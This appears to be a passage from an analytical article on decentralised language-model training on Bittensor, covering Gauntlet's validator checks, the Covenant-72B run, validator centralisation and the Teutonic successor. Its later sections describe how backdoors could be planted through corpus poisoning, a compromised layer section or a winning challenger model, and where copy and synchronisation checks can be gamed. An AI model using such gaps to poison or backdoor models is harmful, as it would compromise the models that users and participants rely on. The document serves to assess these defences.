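The validator also runs cheaper checks on a larger group, which always includes the participants whose updates are currently going into the model. It checks that each update arrived in the short window at the end of the round and has the right format. It also checks that the participant's copy of the model matches its own. For this, each participant sends two values from every tensor, or block of parameters, and the validator computes

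(average absolute difference between the two copies' values)/α

Every round moves each parameter by α, so this estimates how many steps apart the copies are. Suppose α is 0.001 and four sampled values differ by 0.002, 0, 0.002 and 0.002. The average difference is 0.0015, and dividing by α gives 1.5, which is under the limit of 3. The participant has probably missed two steps, which cancelled out for the second value, so the check can understate how far behind a participant is.

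Each failed check cuts the participant's overall score by a quarter. Three failures in a row leave it with 42 percent.

### Catching copied work

Participants upload their updates to online storage that everyone on the network can read. A participant could copy another's update and submit it before the deadline, or register several times and submit the same update under each name. A copy lowers the loss as much as the original, so no one can detect it from the loss score.

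To catch copying, Gauntlet assigns each participant its own part of the corpus in every round. The validator computes the update's loss score on both the assigned text and randomly chosen text. Training on a text usually helps most with that same text, so a better score on the assigned part is evidence that the participant trained on it.

The validator records +1 if the update improved the assigned text more and −1 if it improved the random text more. It keeps a running average of these results, μ:

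new μ = γ × (old μ) + (1 − γ) × (latest result)

The table shows invented figures for an honest participant and a copier, with γ set to 0.9 and both starting at zero. Improvements are reductions in loss, in thousandths.

| Round | Honest: assigned | Honest: random | Honest: μ | Copier: assigned | Copier: random | Copier: μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 10 | 0.10 | 10 | 11 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 11 | 12 | −0.01 | 12 | 10 | 0.01 |
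| 3 | 15 | 11 | 0.09 | 9 | 11 | −0.09 |
| 4 | 13 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 | 9 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 12 | 10 | 0.26 | 10 | 11 | −0.08 |

Both participants improve the random text by the same average amount, 10.4, so the loss score doesn't distinguish them. But the copied update came from training on someone else's text, so on average it improves the copier's assigned part about as much as random text. The copier gets +1 about half the time, so its μ stays near zero. If the honest participant gets +1 in 80 percent of rounds, its μ settles around 0.6.

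A participant's overall score is μ times its rating. If both participants have a rating of 30, the honest one would eventually score about 18 and the copier about zero. Their scores take a while to separate because, with these settings, chance alone typically moves the copier's μ by about 0.23 in either direction.

The test does not account for the size of the difference, so a participant could partly cheat by copying most of an update and training briefly on its assigned text. It would then get +1 more than half the time, though the short submission window makes this difficult.

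The payment formula also discourages people from registering many times. It subtracts the lowest score from everyone's, squares the results and pays participants in proportion to those squares. If ten graphics processors (GPUs) earn a score of 10 working together and 1 each working alone, the single participant's square is 100, while the squares of the ten separate participants total 10. In practice the advantage may be smaller, because a rating may not grow in proportion to computing power.

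### The 1.2-billion-parameter run

Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds on FineWebEdu, a public collection of educational web pages. Each round combined the updates of the 15 participants with the highest overall scores, with equal weight. Validators could measure the loss scores of only five participants per round, so at least ten of the 15 updates were selected based on their senders' records and the quick checks.

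An attacker with a good record can therefore go untested for some time. If 30 participants were active and the validator picked five at random each round, a participant that turned malicious would have a 16 percent chance of going ten rounds without a loss test.

The finished model did about as well as one that Lidin and colleagues trained conventionally for the same number of steps. Both models scored 51.0 percent on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages. On PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, the open model scored 71.4 percent and the conventional one 71.9 percent. The conventional model was trained on 120 billion tokens. The open run used somewhere between 100 and 200 billion, because participants could process more text than the standard script required, so it may have needed more data to get the same result.

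### Covenant-72B

Much of the same team then used Gauntlet for a model 60 times larger. *Covenant-72B*, published in March 2026, describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging compressed updates. The system scaled updates relative to their median length so an abnormally long one couldn't dominate.

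Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on 2 trillion tokens, scored 65.6 percent on MMLU but did better on HellaSwag, with 84.3 to Covenant-72B's 80.6. Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have enjoyed using Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

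Clark also puts the number of participants at about 20, which is roughly right for any one moment. The paper gives several figures:

| Measure | Participants |
|---|---|
| Maximum whose updates could count in one round | 20 |
| Average whose updates did count | 16.9 |
| Average submitting updates | 24.4 |
| Different IDs over the whole run | At least 70 |

The paper treats 70 as a minimum because an ID can pass to a new owner. But one owner can hold several IDs, so the number of separate people or companies could be lower. Each participant was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, which limited who could join and made it expensive for an attacker to run many participants.

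On average, about seven or eight submissions per round didn't count. Some probably failed the checks, but the organisers also kept more participants active than they needed, so that others could replace any that dropped out. This figure therefore doesn't show how many attacks there were.

### Open entry and poisoning

Both runs produced working models even though the organisers didn't choose the participants. This is good evidence that Gauntlet can cope with the ordinary problems of an open network, such as slow connections, outdated copies and people trying to earn more for less work. It is much weaker evidence that Gauntlet can withstand determined attackers. Nobody knows how many attackers took part or what they tried, and Lidin and colleagues had no undefended run for comparison. Their simulation included a participant that had fallen behind but none that was malicious. Most participants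 also had a financial reason to improve the model.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge two remaining risks. The scoring may miss some malicious behaviour, and one bad update may do damage before its sender's weight falls. Their example of the second risk is an enormous update. Scaling all updates to the same size makes such an update much less dangerous, but a harmful update of normal size still counts as one of the 15 being combined.

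A backdoor is the obvious example of the first risk, since random web text is unlikely to contain the trigger. An attacker may not need to join the training, because they can poison the corpus itself by buying expired domains or editing Wikipedia. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) shows that a larger corpus offers little protection. Honest participants would unknowingly train on the poisoned pages, and their updates could pass every check, including the one for copied work.

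Gauntlet's test also requires each participant to send an update to the whole model, but in some systems each participant holds only a few layers and passes its results to the next. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) describes how an attacker who holds one middle section of the model can plant a backdoor during fine-tuning. *SENTINEL* (2026) checks the signals that participants pass along, and presents this as a complement to defences that check updates. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) has validators rerun part of a participant's training and compare the results. Rerunning can show that a participant followed the prescribed steps, but it gives participants less freedom than Gauntlet does to find better ones.

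IOTA was the basis for a larger run than Covenant-72B. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* reports that the run trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 48 GPUs in five US data centres. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* lists open participation as a future goal, so this run adds no evidence about strangers sending updates.

### Trusting the validator

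Bittensor's validators stake tokens, which they can lose for dishonest or faulty work. Several validators score the participants, and a procedure called Yuma consensus combines their scores to decide payments. It gives more influence to validators with more stake and limits scores far from the rest.

In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validator with the largest stake, rather than this procedure, chose the 15 contributors whose updates went into the model. It also supplied the checkpoints, the saved copies of the model that new participants start from. Lidin and colleagues describe this as a simplification that later versions could decentralise. Participants had little choice but to follow the validator's list, because anyone who combined different updates would drift from the validator's model and fail the synchronisation check.

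A dishonest lead validator could therefore favour an accomplice's updates, leave out a rival's or give newcomers an altered checkpoint, even if the corpus was sound. An outsider who knew which text the validator had sampled could recompute a score, but proving that a choice was unfair wouldn't reverse it. Participants didn't need to trust a holder of the test data, since the corpus was public, but they had to trust whoever held the most tokens.

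They also depended on that validator's computer. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report on the 72-billion-parameter run, mentions that the validator sometimes ran out of memory, which could leave participants out of sync.

A small group may be able to hold the most stake. In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) analysed 64 subnets and found that the richest 1 percent of wallets typically held 90 percent of a subnet's stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 percent of wallets held a majority of the stake. The 90 percent figure includes many ordinary participants who have little reason to stake. Among validators alone, the richest 1 percent typically held 66 percent. The data end in February 2025, just before Bittensor changed its rules and well before the Covenant-72B run, so they don't show who could have controlled that run.

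### The split of April 2026

Control also depends on who runs the network. On April 9, 2026, Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, announced that it was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping effective control over the three people who approve network upgrades. Dare also accused Steeves of suspending payments to Covenant AI's subnets. Dare and Steeves had both helped write the Gauntlet paper.

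Steeves denied having the power to suspend payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). Steeves had sold some of the subnets' tokens, which affects payments, but said any holder could do the same. Steeves didn't address the claim about upgrades in the reply.

Steeves then rebuilt the subnet under the name Teutonic. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* quotes Steeves as calling the old mechanism too limited because it forced everyone onto the same hardware. In Teutonic, each participant takes the current best model, improves it by any method and submits a complete replacement, rather than sending an update to be averaged with others.

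dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* documents a run from June 2 to August 10, 2026. The evaluator tested the current model and each challenger on identical passages of 2,048 tokens. The hash of the blockchain block containing the submission determined which passages it used, so a challenger couldn't easily prepare for them. To estimate the role of chance, the evaluator drew 10,000 random resamples of the differences in loss. The challenger won only if the average improvement was above 0.0015 even at the pessimistic end of the estimates, with a 0.1 percent allowance for error.

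Challengers won 203 of 2,163 contests. If every challenger had been exactly at the threshold, luck alone would have produced about two winners, so nearly all of these improvements were probably real. The best model, with only 8.6 billion parameters, scored 75.3 percent on MMLU, eight points above Covenant-72B. The passages came from 12 datasets that the documentation doesn't name, so outsiders can't repeat a contest from the documentation.

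This method measures improvement carefully, but it gives a successful attacker more power than Gauntlet did. Gauntlet dilutes a malicious update by averaging it with 14 others, while a winning challenger controls every parameter, much like the outside company in Goldwasser and colleagues' loan-approval example. A challenger that lowers the loss and also plants a backdoor would win, and every later participant would start from its model.

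Control of a subnet can now also change hands. Learn Bittensor's *Conviction* explains that people can lock up a subnet's tokens to build a score, which grows with the amount locked and the length of time, and the highest scorer can become the subnet's owner. In August 2026, Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026) announced an 18 percent threshold that a challenger has to reach with a single key. The change was meant to make takeovers more expensive, after an earlier upgrade had made them cheaper on most subnets. Since a subnet's creator sets its scoring rules, a buyer who gained the same power could change the test without changing the corpus.
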